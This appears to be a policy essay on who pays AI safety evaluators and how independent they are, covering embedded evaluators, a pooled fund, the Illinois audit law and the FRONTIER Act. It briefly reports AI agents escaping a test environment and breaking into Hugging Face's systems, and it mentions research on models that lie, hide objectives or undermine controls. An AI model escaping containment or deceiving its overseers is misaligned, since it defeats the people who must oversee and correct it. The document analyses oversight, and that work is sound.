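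The field is also small. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on safety evaluation of the most advanced models. METR had 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specializes in testing whether models deceive people, had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

### Evaluators who work inside the companies

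In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, which METR published in August. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). They could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

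The next month, Anthropic promised to "embed" evaluators, meaning outsiders would work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar pledge.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies said they each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the testing of models and their safeguards. Each company would invest an average of at least $200 million a year, more than twice what all twelve banks together owed each year for independent research under the settlement. But neither company is bound to invest this much, and some of the money could go to things other than evaluations.

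This is the developer-pays model. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although Anthropic said the money should come from pooled or government sources, which do not exist yet. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It earns money by helping businesses use AI, so a harsh report on Anthropic's models could make its own clients nervous. Merrill Lynch's analysts had a similar problem, because the business that paid for their research did better when the research was favorable.

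One advantage of Accenture's size is that it could afford to lose Anthropic as a client, since even $200 million a year would be well under 1 percent of its revenue. A nonprofit with 20 staff might not survive losing its main client. The settlement's consultants had to consider the same kind of dependence when they checked whether a research firm had enough other customers.

In October, Anthropic gave employee-like access to METR, which it doesn't pay. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators joined on terms that don't let the company veto their reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent, meaning that they should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

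OpenAI announced its own first group on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. They can publish their findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Evaluator and developer | Who pays the evaluator | The developer's control over the findings |
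|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, review published in October 2026 | METR's donors | Could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
| METR at Anthropic, assessment published in November 2026 | METR's donors | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | No standards yet for what evaluators report |
| METR at OpenAI | METR's donors | Can redact confidential information and request delays |
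| Transluce at OpenAI | Not OpenAI, which covers computing, devices and workspace | Can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside the company |

Two METR documents on Anthropic show that the formal terms of a review can be a poor guide to what the company removes. The October document, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was written under an older agreement that let Anthropic block publication altogether. Anthropic removed nothing, although the review called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared in November under better terms, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could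 help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

The difference probably comes from what the evaluators saw. The October review drew only on Anthropic's internal risk report, while the November assessment relied on much more confidential material. Deeper access gives an evaluator better evidence but also leaves the developer with more to redact. Stock analysts rarely faced this trade-off, because they could work largely from public company accounts that a skeptical customer could also check. When an evaluator can't show its evidence, readers have to trust the evaluator, so who pays it matters more.

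Redaction is not always severe. In a pilot early in 2026, METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where noted, no company redacted anything important to the conclusions.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of one evaluator's terms. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Its findings on released models will be public once OpenAI has asked for any redactions, and the complete version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Committee members can act on what they read, while few of the banks' customers had any reason to act on an independent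 stock report.

Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo stresses its right to publicly explain the limits on its work. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing anything it learns from talking to employees, unless it can establish the point independently.

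The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the access fell short of Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees that its access is not employee-like. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work, because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. An evaluator that a developer might buy has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer, even if the developer pays nothing for the evaluation.

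### What an evaluation costs

Companies and evaluators seldom publish the price of an evaluation. Goyal and colleagues measured how much an evaluation requires of three resources: access to the model's internal workings, data (the number of queries the auditor can make) and computing power. In each experiment they trained a small detector program to do an auditor's job, then varied how much of each resource it had.

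The first task was to measure how differently a simple model treated two groups of people. More queries and a larger detector reduced the error, but access to the model's internals rarely helped much. An auditor with enough money could do this task almost entirely without that access.

The second task was to catch a developer who cheats by answering an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. A detector with access only to the model's final predictions did no better than guessing, no matter how many queries or how much computing power it had. It did better only when it had access to the model's internals.

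The third task was to tell whether a large language model was lying. The researchers scored detectors on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

| What the lie detector had | Score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no view of the model's internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, a view of one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, a view of one internal layer | 0.98 |

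On average, thirty times as much data did not quite make up for seeing one internal layer. Even the best-equipped detectors had an average score of only 0.67 on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on, compared with 0.99 on the familiar kind. These were controlled experiments, two of them on tiny models, so the exact tradeoff between data and access won't carry over to an audit of a leading AI company, but the general result probably will. Some audits need a bigger budget, and others need access that only the developer can give.

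AVERI's budget of $13 million for 14 people over two years works out at about $464,000 per person per year, or roughly $2,000 per working day, including overheads. At that rate, three investigators spending six days at OpenAI would cost about $36,000. Preparation, writing and computing would add to that, but even ten times as much would be trivial next to the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest with Accenture. The Hugging Face investigators had narrow questions and no access to the main model, and more money would not have fixed either problem.

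### The plan for an AI Assessment Fund

Donations can stop, and company fees create a conflict of interest. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, July 2025) proposed that the leading developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Its model was the German inspection associations known as TÜV. The first of these grew out of a group of more than 20 entrepreneurs who organized their own steam boiler inspections after a fatal explosion at a brewery in 1865.

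Under the plan, each company would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which is spending on assets such as data centers and chips. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading developers, would bring the founding members together and provide the initial money, and philanthropists could add to it. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. This arrangement would reduce the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors pool their money.

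The fund would publish rules on who qualifies as an evaluator. Evaluators would need good security and a record of testing models for weaknesses, and they would use approved methods that could change with the technology. They would have to rotate away from an assigned company after a set period, as auditors of listed companies in Britain do. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for evaluators to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

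Under the 2025 proposal, each company would contribute an estimated $10 million to $50 million, based on capital spending of about $19 billion to $100 billion. The table shows those two cases and the spending at which contributions would match the settlement's average of $92 million a year. It also estimates how many staff the money would pay for at AVERI's budgeted cost.

| Capital spending on AI in a year | Contribution at 0.05 percent | Staff at $464,000 each |
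|---|---|---|
| $19 billion | $9.5 million | about 20 |
| $100 billion | $50 million | about 108 |
| $184 billion | $92 million | about 198 |

The company spending $19 billion would pay more than the average settling bank, which owed $7.7 million a year, and the company spending $100 billion would pay more than three times Merrill Lynch's $15 million. Together the two would contribute $59.5 million, about 65 percent of the settlement's yearly average. A few contributors could therefore double a field of a few hundred specialists, if the fund could find qualified people to hire.

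Capital spending is an awkward base for the charge, though. Some AI developers rent most of their computing from cloud companies, and rent is an operating cost. A developer of very capable models could therefore owe little, while the cloud company that owns the data centers owed a lot. A charge on total spending on computing, rented or owned, would fall more directly on the developer. Contributions based on capital spending would also fall when investment fell, which might be when a developer under financial pressure was most tempted to cut corners.

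The plan's other weakness is that contributions are voluntary. A company that disliked an evaluation could stop paying, and its competitors would then have to decide whether to make up the difference. The banks could not stop paying, because each had agreed to a court judgment.

### Other possible payers

In an appendix, *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they audit may end up approving everything, as it says happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. It lists several alternatives to having developers pay for their own audits. Insurers could pay auditors, or a regulator could administer a pool of money. Businesses that use AI in high-stakes or regulated work could pay, or the whole industry could pay through a levy run by an industry body or an independent one. These arrangements could also be combined. The paper considers payment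 by insurers or regulators especially promising because both would want an accurate account of the risk.

It nevertheless recommends none of them. It calls for more research because, with few exceptions, the evidence on how well the alternatives work is limited, and the best model for AI remains unclear. That caution is reasonable for a paper with several dozen contributors, some of whom work at METR, Apollo Research, AVERI and the AI Underwriting Company and so have a stake in the answer. But AI companies are already signing contracts with evaluators, so developers will set the payment model by default if nobody else does.

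### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence for pooled payment comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years to test a different system. They took 473 plants and moved about half of them, picked at random, to new rules:

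1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, and the plant had no say in it.
3. A second team went back and repeated a sample of the auditor's measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat measurements earned more.

The old system produced largely false results. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, which is mostly dust and soot. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 percent. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit.

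Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. Many auditors worked for plants in both groups and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from finding more honest auditors. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants, and the cuts came mainly from the worst polluters.

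The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the pool, the repeat measurements or the bonuses. A fund that copied only the pool might not get the full benefit.

The settlement had only one of these features, and only in part. Independent consultants, rather than the banks, chose the research firms, but each bank had its own budget and consultant, with no common pool. The consultants chose firms on merit and price, so a firm could win work by charging less, whereas Gujarat used a random draw and a fixed fee. The settlement didn't require anyone to check a sample of the reports, and nobody paid more for accurate ones.

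The missing checks would have been easy to add, because share prices provide a free test of any recommendation within a year or so. A bonus based on that test would also have worked against the horizon effect, because the bonus would not have depended on future work.

Checking an AI evaluator's work is harder than checking a pollution reading or a stock recommendation. A second team can repeat a test of whether a model will help with a cyberattack, provided that the developer keeps the same version available, but it can't easily check a judgment that the risk of losing control of a model is low. METR found that much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

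A fund could test evaluators' skill by giving them a model with a known defect. Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and a team that could only send it queries did not. The fund could run similar exercises regularly and pay more to the evaluators who found the defect. Planted defects may be easier to find than real ones, but the results would still be a better guide to skill than reputation alone.

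### Four questions for the pooled fund

The fund's clearest improvement over present practice is that developers would no longer choose their own evaluators, so they couldn't pick a firm they expected to be lenient. The administrator's independence would then matter, because the industry body that convened the founders and supplied the first money could also influence who ran the fund. The settlement's regulators dealt with this risk by keeping the right to reject any consultant, but Koivula and Tlaie propose no equivalent role for a regulator.

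Random assignment would reduce the administrator's discretion, but the field may be too small for it. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have different specialties, and SecureBio focuses on biological risks. If only one or two groups can do a particular test well, a random draw will either pick the same group repeatedly or send the work to a less capable one. Rotation would have the same problem. Both would become more practical as the fund paid for more evaluators to enter the field.

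The plan does less to secure readers for the results. Its long-term hope is that insurers will cut premiums for companies with good evaluations and that liability law will give developers a stronger reason to want them. Until then, the fund would produce reports for the public, much as the settlement did. Gujarat's audits, by contrast, went to a regulator that could punish a plant. An evaluation would have at least one motivated reader if it went to a company's board, a regulator or a large customer with a decision to make.

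Evaluators who do good work would earn a place on the list of eligible evaluators, and presumably more assignments. The plan calls for the four-eyes principle, which requires at least two people to approve a decision. That can catch mistakes, but two people with the same employer can have the same reason to be lenient. The plan includes neither repeat testing by a second team nor pay for accuracy.

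The money has no fixed end date, which is an advantage over the settlement. But it would last only as long as companies chose to contribute, so evaluators might still worry about upsetting the largest contributor. If one company supplied $50 million of a $60 million fund, a critical report on that company would put most of the budget at risk.

Pooled payment also would not settle who controls access to models. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that evaluators may soften their findings because they need a developer's cooperation to test its next model. METR takes no money from developers but still has to accept their redactions. The fund would have to make its members sign standard terms on access and publication before it paid anyone, and a voluntary fund could lose members by requiring this.

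### A charge that companies can't refuse

The levy that funds oversight of American financial auditing has neither of these weaknesses. After a series of accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Each year the board draws up a budget, the SEC approves it, and listed companies pay most of it through an accounting support fee in proportion to their market value. Stockbrokers have also paid a share since 2011. The budget was about $400 million in 2025, more than four times what the banks owed each year under the settlement.

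The fee is hard to avoid because a listed company needs a clean audit opinion, and an accounting firm is not allowed to sign one for a company that is behind on its payments. The charge is spread over thousands of companies, so none of them can threaten the board's budget by objecting to an inspection. It also has no expiry date, so there is no final year in which inspectors have less reason to be careful.

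But the levy pays only for someone to recheck a sample of the audits, as the second team did in Gujarat. Each company still hires and pays its own auditor.

AI auditing could use the same division. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar nonprofit to oversee AI auditors, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. A small levy on developers could fund this oversight even if they kept paying their own auditors. The oversight would cost less than a fund that paid for every evaluation, and it would give an auditor like Accenture a reason to be careful that didn't depend on its client. But because there are only a handful of leading developers, each would pay a large share and have more influence over the levy than any one listed company has over the accounting fee.

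A levy set by law can still be repealed. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the accounting board and moved its work to the SEC. The provision failed in the Senate, where the parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in that kind of bill.

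## The 2026 laws and bills that make developers hire auditors

In 2026, Illinois passed a law that makes large developers hire an outside auditor every year. A bill in Congress would do the same nationally and add a second, government-licensed evaluator for the largest companies. Both let the developer choose its auditor. None of the lawmakers who took up AI audits that year created a pooled fund or a levy to pay the auditors.

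### What Illinois requires

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large developers, but Illinois was the first state to require an annual outside audit.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Only developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year need an audit. From January 1, 2028, each of them must publish and follow a safety framework, which explains how the company decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and what it does to prevent one. The act defines a catastrophe as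 a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property, for example because a model helped somebody make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control.

The audits start on the same date, and a company that crosses the revenue threshold later has 90 days to hire an auditor. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of these models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but whether and how much it pays can't depend on the result.

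The payment rule would have banned bonuses like Merrill Lynch's, which rose when analysts helped win deals. It does not address repeat business, so a developer can pay a flat fee, dislike the report and hire a different auditor the next year without explaining why.

The act also doesn't define "financial interest." Owning shares in the developer must count, but it is less clear whether the term covers a firm like Accenture, which makes money by helping its clients use Anthropic's products. The 2003 settlement was stricter because it also ruled out consultants with significant recent financial ties to the bank.

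The auditor's main task is to decide whether the developer has substantially complied with the act. The report must describe any material departures, assess the company's internal controls, and list the auditor's staff and their conflicts of interest. The act doesn't require anyone to judge whether the framework is good. It lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, but the developer sets its own risk thresholds, so a company that promises little will find it easy to comply.

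An audit like this can still catch a developer that promises tests and then skips them. That resembles the GoTo.com case, in which Merrill Lynch published one view of the company while its analysts held another. An auditor with access to the developer's records could find such a discrepancy much more easily than an outside reader.

The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid copying or note-taking and require the work to be done on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the state's attorney general. The act entitles them only to this redacted version, even if they ask for the report. The developer may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply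 with other laws, but it must describe and justify each redaction.

State officials will therefore usually know no more than the public does. METR's heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic shows how much a public version can leave out. But the legislature exempted unredacted audit reports in officials' possession from public-records requests, so it seems to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps in a lawsuit.

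Only the attorney general can enforce the audit requirement, by suing for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For the smallest company that needs an audit, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. In the version of the bill that the Illinois General Assembly considered before final passage, the penalty clause applies to developers who fail to get an audit but not to auditors who do one badly.

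Large developers also have to share the cost of administering the act through a small levy, like the one that funds the accounting oversight board. But the act doesn't require the agency to use the money to recheck audits.

### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of outside check

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on July 23, 2026. It replaced a draft of nearly 300 pages that more than 200 state legislators had opposed because it would have overridden many state AI laws.

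The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides the developers it covers by size and asks more of the biggest.

| | Illinois, large developer | FRONTIER Act, large developer | FRONTIER Act, very large developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Over $500 million in the last calendar year | Over $50 million in 36 months | Over $5 billion in 36 months |
| Spending on AI development | No test | At least $1 billion in 36 months | At least $10 billion in 36 months |
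| Yearly compliance audit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assessment by a licensed IVO | No | No | Yes, with reports at least every six months |

The bill's compliance audit follows the Illinois version almost word for word, including the rules on financial interests and payment. It would begin within a year of enactment, and the auditor would need no license. Unlike the Illinois version, the bill would require a developer that redacts a document before publishing it to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy. Another clause gives officials only the redacted audit report, so the two clauses need reconciling.

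Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department to assess AI developers. A new under secretary for AI security would issue the licenses. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework and practices were adequate, which is much harder than checking whether the developer had followed its own rules. Its work would cover models the developer used only internally as well as those it released.

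The bill defines a model as adequately safe if the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk that remains. If a model should bring $50 billion in benefits and a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the chance of disaster must be below 5 percent. A lenient IVO might put the chance at 4 percent and a strict one at 6 percent, and neither could prove the other wrong. An official trying to spot a lenient IVO would have little to judge it by except its reasoning.

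### Licenses and deadlines

An applicant for a license would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, disclose its sources of funding, and submit a plan explaining how it would assess developers and keep its methods up to date. The under secretary would have to revoke a license on finding any of the following:

- the IVO's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work;
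- a change had compromised its independence from the industry;
- a model it had verified did not meet the safety standard;
- new technology had made its methods obsolete;
- it had broken its other duties under the bill.

Under an exception to the fourth ground, the IVO keeps its license if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives an IVO a reason to report problems in writing, because it could lose its license over one it left out. It might also encourage IVOs to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

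The bill sets a timetable for each report and the developer's response.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| IVO sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time | At least every six months |
| Developer tells the IVO what it will do about the recommendations | 14 days after receiving the report |
| IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough | 7 days after the developer's answer |
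| Developer sends the department its response, including the IVO's opinion | 30 days after receiving the report |
| Developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report | 30 days after receiving the report |
| IVO reports that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds | 7 days after reaching that conclusion |
| IVO refers an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary | 72 hours after identifying it |

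The report goes to the developer and officials at the same time, so the developer can't shorten it before officials see it. The IVO must also describe any limits on its access. The under secretary could review redactions that officials thought excessive, and could order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings. This extra assessment is the closest either the Illinois act or the bill comes to the repeat measurements in Gujarat. But the under secretary would decide when to order one, so an IVO couldn't be sure its work would be rechecked, and the bill doesn't require a different IVO to do the extra assessment.

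Missing the deadlines could cost a very large developer up to $1 million a day. If the secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk, a provisional order could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, and a final order could do so for 90 days at a time. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. These powers are much stronger than those of Illinois officials, who can't suspend a model.

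### The bill's status in December 2026

LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that the July bill was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced and had no further action by early September. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a December 4 newsletter, reports that Trahan has since published a revised version without Obernolte, though the two are still talking.

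Two other proposals now compete with the revised bill. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use IVOs and require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

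None of the three would override stronger state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas including outside auditing. If courts had counted the Illinois audits as a new obligation, the clause would have prevented them.

Developers may soon face a federal requirement. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. That deadline is a year before the audits in Illinois start.

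### Certification as a legal defense

Other states have tried to reward developers for getting checked. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil 2026) describes two versions. California's SB 813, which failed in the 2026 session, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met standards set by a private body accredited by the state attorney general. Connecticut passed a milder version in the spring, a multiyear pilot in which the state's consumer protection department can approve up to five IVOs. A company with an IVO's certificate gets some help in court but can still lose.

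Legal protection makes a certificate valuable, so developers might seek audits voluntarily, but it also makes lenient auditors more attractive. Weil argues that a company with full legal protection has a reason to do only what earns the certificate, even if another cheap precaution would prevent harm. Connecticut's partial protection should reduce that problem, because a jury could still consider whether a certified company had been careless. IVOs have less reason to invest in staff and methods under a pilot than under a permanent program, because the pilot's sponsors could decide not to continue it.

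The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, asks the companies that sign it to arrange outside evaluations of their most capable models in addition to their own tests. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a developer a recognized way to show that it is meeting its duties under the EU's AI Act. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and couldn't find one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

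### What changes when the client controls renewal

Under the settlement, outsiders chose the research, and it went to customers, who mostly ignored it. Under the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses the auditor, and the results go to officials as well as the public.

An official at the Commerce Department would receive each IVO report directly, the developer would have to answer by a deadline, and the official could act on both. Low public interest would therefore matter much less than it did at Credit Suisse First Boston. Illinois's officials are in a weaker position, because they see a redacted report about compliance and can threaten only modest penalties.

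The effect of an open-ended duty is harder to judge. Neither the Illinois audit nor the federal one has an end date, so auditors would have no known final year in which to cut corners. Such a final year is the simplest explanation for the decline in settlement-funded research. But the prospect of another contract encourages good work only if the person awarding it wants good work. The settlement's consultants had no stake in a favorable opinion, so a research firm that wanted its contract renewed had some reason to be accurate. An auditor that wants an AI developer to rehire it has a reason every year to be agreeable.

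Lawmakers could keep the open-ended duty but no longer let the developer decide whether to renew its auditor. An official could assign auditors, or developers could propose one and need approval to dismiss it. A weaker rule would make developers announce and explain any change of auditor, as listed companies in the United States already must when they change accountants. This would cost almost nothing and would alert Commerce and the public if a company replaced its auditor soon after a harsh report.

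The July bill bans result-based pay for compliance auditors but not for IVOs. The Commerce Department would have to address IVOs' pay in its conflict-of-interest regulations.

### The credit-rating objection and the replies to it

Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, compares IVOs with the credit-rating agencies that graded mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The companies selling the securities chose and paid the agencies and could switch if one was strict, so competition pushed the agencies to be lenient. He expects developers to shop for an IVO in the same way. Competition among IVOs, which is meant to raise quality, will lower it if developers want easy grades.

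The idea that Weil criticizes comes mainly from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar. In the "regulatory markets" she proposes, governments set safety outcomes and license private regulators, and developers must buy oversight from one of them. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a version he calls private governance, which he compares to bank supervision. Fathom, a nonprofit, turned his version into model legislation and backed SB 813. They argue for private verifiers on the grounds that legislators understand AI less well than the companies do and that fixed rules soon go out of date.

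Supporters of these plans respond to the shopping problem by saying that the government can revoke the license of a verifier that grades too easily. How well this works depends on how likely revocation is. Suppose each client brings an IVO $5 million in profit a year, and a client that gets a harsh report has a 30 percent chance of leaving. If the government revokes the IVO's license, it loses all its clients.

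| IVO's position | Expected yearly loss from a harsh report | Yearly loss if the license goes | Chance of revocation at which leniency stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| One client | $1.5 million | $5 million | 30% |
| Four clients, and only the criticized one might leave | $1.5 million | $20 million | 7.5% |
| Four clients, and each might leave | $6 million | $20 million | 30% |

An IVO with several clients has more to lose from a scandal than from offending one of them, so a modest threat is enough. The threat has to be four times as large if developers talk to one another and all avoid a strict IVO. The market will probably have only a few very large developers, which compete closely and watch each other's regulatory problems, so the last row may be more accurate than the second.

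A government office would find it hard to achieve a 30 percent chance of revocation. Weil argues that private verifiers are used because government lacks expertise, and that an agency would need that same expertise to second-guess them on technical questions. His concern is reasonable, especially when the question is whether a model's benefits outweigh a small chance of disaster. But he overstates it, because checking a sample of the work, as in Gujarat, takes fewer experts than doing all of it. The Commerce Department could also test IVOs with planted defects, as a pooled fund could.

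Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act gave CAISI a role in overseeing IVOs and authorized $100 million a year for it through fiscal year 2029. The July bill dropped this. Its only fee for developers covers the cost of keeping a register of them, so the office that licenses IVOs would depend on what Congress appropriates.

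King also relies on reputation. He argues that each verifier would build up a track record, and that no developer would want one known for being slow or incompetent, or for charging more. This is a good reason to expect verifiers to be quick, competent and cheap, but not to expect them to be strict, because a developer can value all three qualities and still prefer a verifier that gives it the benefit of the doubt. The rating agencies also had reputations to protect, and that did not make them strict.

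An IVO's reputation would matter more if people other than the developer based decisions on it. An investor or large business customer might trust a stricter IVO's approval more, which would give developers a reason to hire that IVO. The bill would help outsiders compare IVOs by making redacted reports public. But it treats all licenses as equal, so a developer that only wanted to comply could hire the most lenient licensed IVO.

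Supporters often point to Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products and is widely trusted even though manufacturers pay for its tests. Weil thinks this works because the people who buy a toaster are the ones it might burn, so they want an honest mark and manufacturers want to sell to them. The victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have bought anything from the developer, and their preferences don't affect its sales.

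Ball's comparison with bank supervision is weaker. The examiners who inspect a bank work for its supervisor, and the bank can't replace one whose findings it dislikes. An IVO hired by the developer is more like the outside accountant that a bank hires.

Evidence from other fields doesn't settle the matter. Billings and colleagues found no significant bias in company-paid stock research, but the polluting plants in Gujarat are a closer match because the law made them hire auditors. The auditors they chose failed to report most of the violations. Gujarat did less to deter its auditors from misreporting than the FRONTIER Act would, so the comparison is more relevant to the risk in Illinois, where auditors need no license and nobody has a duty to check their work.

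The July bill would make licensed IVOs immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. Victims could sue only over deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Immunity may attract firms that would otherwise fear ruin from a single mistake, but it would also leave a careless IVO with little to lose except its license.

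### Whether enough auditors exist

Latham & Watkins warns that the Illinois rules will sharply limit the choice of auditors at first. Accounting and compliance firms may lack experts in AI safety, and AI safety researchers often lack audit experience or the independence the act requires. The law firm suggests that developers start looking for auditors now. It says firms that already audit cybersecurity or algorithms might learn the work by 2028.

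Some of the best-qualified groups may not want the job. METR takes no money from AI companies, so it would have to change its policy or do audits for free. The Illinois act would allow an unpaid audit, since a developer "may" pay the auditor but doesn't have to. METR's free use of the companies' models might still raise the question of whether it has a financial interest in them. Other evaluators who want to sell tools or research to developers would face a similar question.

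The obstacle is more likely to be finding auditors than paying for them. Ten people working full time on one very large developer would cost an IVO about $4.6 million a year, at the $464,000 per person that AVERI budgets. That is 0.14 percent of what a company at the bill's $10 billion threshold spends on AI development in an average year. Five developers would need 50 people, but the field had only a few hundred specialists in January 2026, and many of them already work for the governments and nonprofits that would be checking the IVOs.

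The FRONTIER Act deals with this by giving very large developers a year to hire an IVO, starting when the Commerce Department licenses the first one with room for a client. The department would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules, so the first assessments could come about eighteen months after enactment even without delays. If no qualified firm applied, the assessments would never start. The yearly compliance audit has a fixed deadline and would go ahead either way.

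If only one or two IVOs were licensed, developers would have little chance to shop for an easier grade, so the credit-rating problem would shrink. But the government would find it hard to revoke a license if that left developers with nobody to hire, so an IVO would have less fear of losing its license. Licensing more IVOs would make both revocation and shopping easier. It is therefore a safe way to fix the shortage only if the Commerce Department can tell strict IVOs from lenient ones.

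The July bill would require GAO to report each year on the number of licensed IVOs, whether they can meet demand, and what threatens their independence. This would give GAO a better starting point than it had with the settlement, which it reviewed after the research purchases had ended.

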